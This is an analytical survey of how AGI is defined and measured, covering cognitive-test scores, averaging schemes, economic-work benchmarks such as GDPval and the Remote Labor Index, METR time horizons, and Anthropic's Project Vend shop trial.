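Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. That range can widen gradually, but their grid divides it into only two columns. A program that plays every board game falls in the same column as one that plays only Go, although the first is clearly more general.

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) keeps the percentiles and adds "broad AI" between narrow and general. It places current language models between broad AI and AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree, with five grades above a null value.

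| Grade | Scope | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1 | One task, without transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A group of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks in every domain | None |

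The examples support rating autonomy separately. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own autonomy scale, which also runs from 0 to 5, Waymo's car gets a 4 because it drives in real traffic with little human help, while ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 2 even though it is more general.

The grades distinguish well between narrow systems but less well between language models. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get G.3, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider Claude better at pursuing complex goals and more able to act on the world. They define G.4 by a "majority" of domains, so somebody still has to list and count them. The grades also give no percentiles, so "operating successfully" could mean anything from adequate to brilliant. The two scales would work better together, with the five grades replacing the two columns in Morris and colleagues' grid.

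### How people use the scale now

Google DeepMind's framework for testing cognitive abilities, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), describes the levels as the company's first step towards measuring progress. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test AI agents, also treats autonomy as a separate dimension, one of five it uses to sort existing tests.

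In public, however, the company's leaders often speak of AGI as a single endpoint. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes Hassabis as saying that AGI must be creative enough to invent a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. Hassabis also requires "physical intelligence", such as an athlete's control of the body. Morris and colleagues require much less of a Competent AGI and explicitly exclude physical tasks.

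In an interview with Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, Legg used three stages instead of six levels: minimal AGI, full AGI and artificial superintelligence. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, a minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while a full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including composing symphonies and developing scientific theories. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

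### What "minimal" requires

Legg had described the same minimum in 2023, in Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, but called it simply AGI. He defined it as a machine with at least the cognitive abilities that people typically have. He would accept that a system had reached it if the system matched people on a wide range of tests and nobody could find, "even with effort", a cognitive task on which it fell below human level. By the time of the later podcast, he wanted human teams to search for weak points for months, with access to every detail of the system.

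A minimal AGI needs less skill than a Competent AGI but can have fewer gaps in its abilities. Legg's definition concerns the tasks that most people can do, whereas a Competent AGI has to reach a higher level of skill on most tasks. A system that matched the median lawyer, accountant and programmer but couldn't follow a video might be a Competent AGI, but it would not be a minimal AGI, because most people can follow a video. A system could also be a minimal AGI without any professional skill. Legg's definition therefore only approximately fits the Competent level, to which Morris and colleagues match it.

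The tests that Legg described to Patel focus on ordinary abilities. He said that benchmarks in 2023 did not measure episodic memory (the memory of particular events) or the understanding of streaming video. He also said that AI already spoke more languages than he did and could solve maths and physics problems better than he ever could. Those strengths don't make up for a weakness in an ordinary ability.

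It is harder for a developer to prepare for a team that searches for failures than for a fixed list of tests. But a team with full access and months to look could surely also find questions that fool most people, as the question about the ship's captain fooled most of the French pupils. Every weakness the team finds therefore has to be compared with human performance. Legg's test also doesn't specify who decides which tasks are typical or how large the teams should be.

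For years, Legg kept to his forecast of a 50 per cent chance by 2028. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says he was still "comfortable" with it in September 2026 and thought it premature to declare that AGI had arrived. In late November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that he had raised the figure to 65 per cent, for AGI before 2028. The report omits the word "minimal", but it gives his earlier figure as 50 per cent, which he had attached to minimal AGI, so the new figure probably refers to minimal AGI too. If "before 2028" is meant literally, that leaves about 13 months.

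Inc. Russia connects the change with a series of scientific results that researchers had produced with AI that month. In one, a mathematician at Anthropic worked with Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof had passed the main technical checks, but the institute that offers a prize for it had not yet recognised it. Such a result is direct evidence of AI's peak performance, but minimal AGI depends on its weakest abilities. The result could still justify a higher forecast if the same systems help researchers fix the remaining weaknesses.

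## Scoring AI with human cognitive tests

Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks that an AGI would have to handle, but intelligence tests provide such a list, which psychologists have spent more than a century developing for people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts these tests to score AI models out of 100. It defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and a model must score 100 to qualify. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

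The paper's 33 authors include Marcus, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to develop the theory behind the tests. They leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind rather than limbs and sensors, and economic value because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions.

### A map of human abilities

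In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use factor analysis to find how few underlying dimensions could account for such a pattern. A simple version finds the weighted total of the test scores, called the first principal component, that captures the most variation between people.

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and intelligence researchers call the common factor in their scores *g*. Its strength can be measured by how much of the variation in scores the first principal component accounts for. With four tests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic, puzzles and memory, that share is 25 per cent if the tests are unrelated (a correlation of 0), 62.5 per cent if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, since (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4 = 0.625, and 100 per cent if they always agree (a correlation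 of 1). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the usual figure for human tests at 40 to 60 per cent. Psychologists still dispute whether *g* is a real capacity of the mind or only a convenient index, because overlapping mental processes could produce the same correlations.

Some tests also form clusters. Vocabulary, for instance, correlates more strongly with general knowledge than with reaction time. In 1993, John Carroll surveyed many such studies and arranged the results in three layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities in the middle and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory combines his scheme with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who distinguished the ability to solve new problems from accumulated knowledge. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person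 at a time now follow this theory, at least implicitly.

### Ten abilities and their points

Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten broad abilities from the theory and give each a maximum of ten points.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the aims of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document | 6 | 10 |
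| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story from the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the flat pattern that won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
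| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Respond as soon as a signal appears | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability's ten points are split among narrower skills. General knowledge, for example, has two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. A model earns one science point for top marks in physics, chemistry or biology on the Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take at school for university credit, and both points for top marks in two of them. An essay grade of 4 out of 6 on a graduate admissions test is enough for all three writing points.

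A model earns both points for arithmetic if it scores more than 95 per cent on GSM8K and passes checks for memorised answers. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend altering the questions, much as Mirzadeh and colleagues did.

They define the tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and let graders use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train for the exam, but two graders may give the same model different totals.

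Neither model scored any points for long-term memory storage. Four points were available for forming associations, such as linking a name to a face or remembering how a user likes a balance sheet formatted. Another three were for remembering the gist of stories, films and events, and three for exact recall of details such as an address or a shopping list. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deficit "amnesia" because the model has to relearn the context in every interaction. Clerk, the hypothetical model from the first section, has the same weakness.

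Developers often get around a model's weak long-term memory by giving it a huge amount of text at once, such as all the code of a program. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strong ability compensates for a weak one. They argue that this workaround is expensive and fails on work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience. Search engines can similarly hide a model's tendency to make up facts. GPT-5 scored zero out of four points on the test for this weakness.

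In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which was then a year old. Later models might well gain points for vision or memory, but GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so even proving the Riemann hypothesis would not give a later model a higher score there.

Full marks are also harder to reach than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 per cent describes someone who has mastered every area tested, rather than a typical university graduate. A historian who had forgotten calculus would fall short. A deaf physicist would also fall short, losing most of the points for auditory processing, though nobody would doubt the physicist's general intelligence.

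### One total or ten scores

A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for the tenth scores 90 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example themselves, with memory storage as the missing ability, and warn that the total could be misleading. They recommend publishing all ten scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps a single number but objects to the ordinary average because it lets excellence in one ability make up for complete failure in another.

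The geometric mean does not allow this. To calculate it, one multiplies the ten scores, written as fractions of 1, and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Both averages belong to a family of generalised means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and it gives the harmonic mean when p is −1. For very large negative values of p, the result is close to the lowest score.

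Fourati avoids choosing one value by averaging M(p) over the whole range from −1 to 1, which amounts to measuring the area under its curve:

Integrated score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

Because negative powers of zero are undefined, he replaces every zero with 0.000001. The table shows his results for the two models as percentages, followed by the same calculation for two invented systems.

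| System | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Integrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |
| Nine abilities at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 81 | 25 | 0 | 38 |
| All ten abilities at 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |

Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58, but the detailed scores in his appendix add up to 57. The column for p = 0 shows 16 and 25 because he replaced zeros in the scores. Without that change, both geometric means would be 0.

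The integrated score is extremely sensitive to changes in abilities that score near zero. If GPT-5's memory storage improved from 0 to 1 per cent of the human standard, its ordinary average would rise by a tenth of a point, but its integrated score would jump from 24 to about 36. Fourati simulates an improvement to 30 per cent, which by his formula raises the integrated score to about 56. He regards such jumps as a merit because fixing a critical weakness should help the whole system, but a measure that rises by half after a one-point gain in memory is a poor guide to progress.

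Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's score of 24 per cent is closer than 58 per cent to its ARC-AGI-2 results, which ranged from about 10 to 18 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things and the match depends on how hard the puzzles are. He also applies the geometric mean within each ability, which cuts GPT-5's reasoning score from 70 to 19 per cent because the model failed one small part, working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback. The more finely testers divide an ability, the more chances there are for a zero to lower the result.

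His better argument is that abilities depend on one another, so a weak memory limits what good reasoning can achieve. Human cases support this only in part. Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he needed care for the rest of his life. How much a missing ability matters depends on the work. A model needs long-term storage to run a lawsuit for a year, but not to answer single legal questions.

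The choice of average affects claims about progress but not the threshold. No ability can score more than 100 per cent, so every mean in the family equals 100 only when all ten scores are 100.

### Whether the tests measure the same thing in machines

Psychologists use intelligence tests to predict much of a person's behaviour from a small sample. They can rely on these predictions because they have checked them against people's results at school and at work. The same task may reveal something else in a machine. For example, a person who hears four nonsense words and repeats them in alphabetical order has to hold them in mind, but a language model has the words in its prompt, so its task is more like sorting a written list.

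A person's reaction time reflects how their nervous system works, but a model's response time also depends on its chips and network connection. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's framework, therefore leaves speed out of its list of cognitive abilities and recommends measuring it separately. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of their AGI score, so running the same model on a faster computer could raise its score.

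Krakauer examined whether models' scores share a common factor, as people's do. He treated 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 as the people and 14 benchmarks as the tests. Only 42 per cent of the scores were available, so his main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all five of these benchmarks: GSM8K, a general knowledge exam, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science questions. The first principal component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, far more than in people. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had earlier found about 66 per cent in a sample of 591 models.

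Part of Krakauer's 90 per cent arises only because newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, taller children read better because older children are both taller and better at reading. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model's score was above or below it. All the correlations were still positive, and the common factor still accounted for 77 per cent of the variation.

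The factor is real in the sense that a model that does unusually well on one of these exams will probably do well on the others. But it may have a different cause from *g* in people. The models learned from much the same text, and their developers worked to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Studies that Hendrycks and colleagues cite found that models' abilities closely follow the amount of computing used to train them, so the factor may largely reflect how much money developers spent on computing. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it "artificial general achievement", because it resembled accumulated knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems. Since Krakauer's five benchmarks all consist of text, the factor is weak evidence of how well models do on memory storage, vision or hearing.

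The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a weakening of this factor. It accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 per cent among those released in the following six months. On a set of four benchmarks, its share fell to 64 per cent for later models, which included the first reasoning models. Krakauer thinks companies stopped following the same approach of building ever larger models and began to specialise in reasoning, programming or tool use.

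That is plausible, but the first two figures come from seven models each and the last from four, too few for a statistical test. His tests show that a common factor existed in each of the two earlier periods, but not that it weakened. High scores could also explain the apparent weakening. When most models score above 90 per cent on a benchmark, as happened with several of these, the remaining differences are small and partly random, so correlations with other benchmarks tend to fall.

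Krakauer also removed the common factor from the scores and found that seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks were then negatively correlated. He concludes that apparently general models contain hidden specialisms, with gains on one kind of task coming at the expense of another. However, the calculation itself produces most of this effect. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the factor, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average from its five scores. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. Competition mathematics remained positively correlated with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming, and these results are more informative.

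Krakauer thinks the claim that a model is approaching AGI should be a claim about these correlations. But a correlation describes how systems in a group differ, so a single system has none. If ten models all had full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, their scores would not differ, so there would be no common factor. The factor was strongest among models of GPT-4's generation, and GPT-4 scored 27 per cent on those tests.

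### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, also divides intelligence into ten parts, drawing on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as on intelligence tests. Eight are basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which covers speech, text, movement and control of a computer
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
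- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing a wrong impulse

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. DeepMind's list has no separate faculty for general knowledge or mathematics. It does have one for social ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues spread over several of their ten abilities. DeepMind left creativity out because the quality of a new idea is hard to judge objectively, but the framework covers related abilities such as switching between ways of thinking.

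The two approaches differ most in how they compare AI with people. Hendrycks and colleagues chose their pass marks themselves, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* criticises existing tests, including theirs, for lacking robust human comparisons. It proposes giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, using the same instructions and tools as the AI system. It also proposes keeping the tasks private and having an independent body check both the tasks and the results. For each faculty, testers would report the percentage of people the system outperforms, with a margin of error.

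This produces a profile rather than a total, so there is no need to choose how to average the scores. The framework distinguishes systems that fall below the human median on at least one faculty, those above the median on all ten, and those at the 99th percentile on all ten. It describes the middle group as matching at least half of the human sample, which understates their performance because few people are above the median on all ten. Only one person in 1,024 would be if the faculties were unrelated, and one in eleven if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve.

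The two frameworks also treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a model has each ability itself, so they switch tools off for tasks such as arithmetic. DeepMind's researchers would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what users get and because outsiders often can't separate its parts. They admit that this is like concluding that people become more intelligent when they pick up a calculator. Krakauer agrees with DeepMind's researchers, comparing a test without tools to one that forbids a literate person to write anything down.

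This disagreement matters most for memory storage. Suppose a company lets its model save notes in a file and read them the next day. If the notes work, the system can recall yesterday's story and would get credit for that under DeepMind's approach. Hendrycks and colleagues might see another contortion. They would be right if the model could look up the notes but did not get better at the job the way an employee would. A test that measures improvement over several weeks would distinguish looking up notes from learning better than a rule about tools would.

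The framework has so far described only hypothetical profiles, because several of the faculties lack good tests. To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle invited the public to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* offered 200,000 dollars in prizes for entries submitted between 17 March and 16 April 2026. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), by an entrant who built a test of executive functions, describes a familiar motive, which is that existing benchmarks mix up recall and reasoning. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes tests of metacognition and executive functions, the second of which won a track prize. Such entries test single faculties, and without results from a representative human sample they can't yet place a model on DeepMind's scale.

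In November 2026, Google DeepMind launched another benchmark on Kaggle, this one for reliability. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced 544 prompts, all simple, everyday questions. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) explains that a model has to answer them correctly every time rather than just once. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time on each attempt has only about a 90 per cent chance of being right ten times in a row. The launch included 50,000 dollars in prizes for people who find tasks that the leading models still fail. This is a small public version of the search for weak points that Legg wants before anyone declares a minimal AGI.

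## Defining AGI by paid work and measuring autonomy

Employers give applicants reasoning tests mainly to predict how well they will do a job, so it is reasonable to judge AI directly by how well it does the job. OpenAI's April 2018 charter takes this approach, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) took this to mean machines "smarter than people", though the definition does not mention intelligence.

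### The employment test

The idea of defining AGI by paid work goes back at least to 2005, when Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed an "employment test". A machine would pass if it could do the jobs people ordinarily do, and researchers could measure progress by the share of jobs machines did acceptably. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks this test as harder than one that requires a robot to attend university and earn a degree. The sample jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner, a job no program can do without a body.

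Nilsson argued that human-level AI would make it possible to automate most paid tasks. But automating those tasks would not prove that AI had reached human level, because ten thousand narrow programs, each built for one task, might do the same work. Nilsson wanted researchers to build general systems that people could teach to do any job. OpenAI's charter refers to "systems" in the plural and does not require any one of them to be general, so a large enough collection of narrow tools might qualify as AGI.

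### What the charter leaves open

"Highly autonomous" doesn't specify how long a system must work alone or how much supervision it can have, so it is unclear whether a system that drafts a contract alone but waits for a lawyer's approval would qualify. OpenAI cofounders Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" instead in *The OpenAI Mission*, when OpenAI set up a new company to raise more capital. That is a much weaker condition, because simple machines such as dishwashers are also automated.

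The phrase "outperform humans" does not specify which humans or which tasks. Clerk, the hypothetical model from the first section, matches the median professional at 900 of 1,000 kinds of desk task, without necessarily outperforming them, and beats every living specialist at only 40. Cost complicates the comparison further, because a translation program that does slightly worse work than a professional at a thousandth of the price might still take most of the market.

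"Most economically valuable work" is the hardest phrase to define, because "most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages. An AI system that does all desk work better than people but can't do anything physical could meet the definition by one of these measures and fail it by another.

| Kind of work | Workers | Hourly wage | Wages per hour, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work | 40 | 50 dollars | 2,000 dollars |
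| Physical work | 60 | 25 dollars | 1,500 dollars |

The system covers 57 per cent of the work by wages and 40 per cent by hours, so it is an AGI only if we count wages. Suppose competition from the system pushes the desk wage down to 20 dollars. Desk work then accounts for 800 of 2,300 dollars, or 35 per cent, and the system stops being an AGI without losing any ability. Fixing the list of work and its wages at one date would prevent this, but the result would depend on the date chosen. If the date were 1800, for example, modern farm machinery would cover a large share of the work, because most workers then farmed and the machinery outperforms them at much of what they did.

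### GDPval: experts compare finished work

OpenAI's researchers have since built a test of paid work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), named after gross domestic product. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. Within these, they chose the 44 mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings, which together come to about 3 trillion dollars a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned examples of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, usually with files attached, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

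For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared a model's product with the professional's without being told which was which. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that style may have revealed some models, and that Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of the comparisons. It did particularly well on layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate. The models dated from 2025, and later ones would presumably score higher.

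A near-even score against experts does not mean that a firm could halve its staff, because somebody has to find out which half of the work is good. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the saving for a simple routine in which an expert tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task if it is not good enough:

Expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − *w*) × expert's own time

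Here *w* is the model's success rate. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, checking its work took 109 minutes, and the expert working alone took 404 minutes. With *w* at 0.39, the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it this way saved only 11 per cent of the expert's time. The older GPT-4o succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time, and using it would have taken longer than having the expert work alone.

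The calculation is unfair to the model in one respect, since a professional's work may also need checking. On the other hand, it leaves out the damage caused by disastrous mistakes. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing entries rated about 3 per cent of them catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers.

### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on entire freelance jobs. Its 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork, cover fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars, though some took more than 100 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable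 client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. These were cheaper than average, worth 1,720 of a possible 143,991 dollars, or 1.2 per cent of the total value. Evaluators rated 46 per cent of the agents' deliverables as poor and 36 per cent as incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes.

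Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time. This figure offers little reassurance, because two people who each accepted 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree 95 per cent of the time by both rejecting nearly everything. The researchers also checked every AI success again for their cost calculations, which is a better safeguard.

Scores have risen very fast since then. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5. Some of the increase came from a better harness, which allowed each agent up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent to criticise the work. On the leaderboard of 10 November, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*. Opus 5.5 was next with 21.3 per cent,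 then GPT-6 Astra with 20.8. The Center for AI Safety says the top score is doubling every three months. That roughly fits the record so far, but two more doublings would take the top score past 100 per cent.

Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with its maker's harness but failed about four out of five freelance projects.

### Good at tasks, bad at projects

In the original studies of paid work, GPT-5 scored about 39 per cent on GDPval and 1.7 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. Several differences between the tests help explain the gap.

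GDPval's requests contain everything the model needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42 per cent of their length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. The work also differs in kind, since office documents make up much of GDPval, while the freelance projects include many animations and 3D models, which an agent has to inspect by eye. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was a crude, untextured shape.

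A project also fails if any essential part of it fails, so small error rates add up, as they can in long solutions to Apple's puzzles. A small improvement on each part can therefore greatly increase the share of projects that succeed. If a job has ten independent parts, raising the success rate on each part from about 84 to 92 per cent would account for the rise from Fable 5.1's 17.9 per cent on the November leaderboard to Fable 5.2's 41.3 per cent.

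A single missing skill probably explains many failures on the Remote Labor Index better than accumulated errors do. Accumulated errors alone would make longer projects fail more often. That happens on GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index stays flat or even rises slightly with the hours a person needed. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

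Even the freelance projects are easier to hand over than most jobs because they exclude teamwork and conversations with the client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude that the tasks in both tests are so self-contained that high scores would not imply that AI could take over entire digital professions.

### METR's time horizon

METR, the research organisation from the first section, tries to measure how long a task can be before an AI agent is likely to fail. When it introduced the approach, in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers observed that agents had more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step. The method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains it, has four steps:

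1. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and estimates the time where it has no reliable measurements.
2. The AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR scores the attempts automatically.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
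4. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it passes through 80.

The curve is a logistic one, which can be written in a simple form:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 1/2. For a chance of 80 per cent, (*t*/*h*)^*b* has to be 1/4. The 80 per cent horizon is therefore half the 50 per cent horizon if *b* is 2, but only a sixteenth of it if *b* is 0.5.

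Real curves are shallow. In February 2026, METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50 per cent and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80 per cent. A curve through those two points has a *b* of about 0.53 and gives these chances:

| Time a person needs | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour 3 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 14 hours 30 minutes | 50% |
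| 40 hours | 37% |

On the same curve, the agent would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks that take a person about nine seconds. That figure is not trustworthy, because METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure such high reliability. But it shows that a 50 per cent horizon is of little use to an employer who can't tolerate mistakes.

The curve is shallow partly because tasks that take people the same time differ greatly in how hard they are for a machine. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time fully determined difficulty, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

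A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long they take people, and not how long the agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The human times are for newcomers, such as contractors who have never seen the project, and a regular employee might need much less time. METR adds that most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. In its follow-up work, agents did considerably worse when people judged the overall result than they did on automatic tests.

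### Beyond 16 hours

By the spring of 2026, the best models were solving most of METR's tasks. With so few failures, it is hard to tell at what task length a model's success rate falls, so the result depends on choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50 per cent horizons of some recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

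On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a set of tasks that now includes much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These results call for some caution because METR estimated how long people would need for the added tasks.

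The models did worse on the tasks in the update that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit ARC Prize's view that reasoning models do well only where a computer can check the answers, which is hard to do for a task like choosing a research direction.

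The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the chart misleads even about technical work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he cites internal data from OpenAI and Google that show much shorter horizons on the companies' own work, and says the gap with the forecasts is growing. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because those are the ones a program can mark. This is a serious objection to forecasts of automated programmers that simply extend METR's trend. But company data are also biased, since employees choose which tasks to give an agent and may give it harder ones as it improves.

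### An AI shopkeeper

Running a business involves much that these tests leave out, such as customers who bargain and decisions whose effects appear weeks later. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic described the trial in *Project Vend* (2025). The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and answered customers' messages, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

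Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products but bad at making money. A customer offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost 15 dollars online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It let staff talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop's net worth fell from about 1,000 dollars to under 800, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

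None of these decisions was difficult on its own. A model that could write working software could surely have compared 100 dollars with 15 if asked, but Claudius had to notice without a prompt that the comparison was needed. The model is now old, and Anthropic later reported better results from newer models with improved record-keeping and stricter procedures. It is unclear how much of that improvement reflects greater autonomy, because procedures that people design are also a form of supervision.

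### Whether economic value is the right measure

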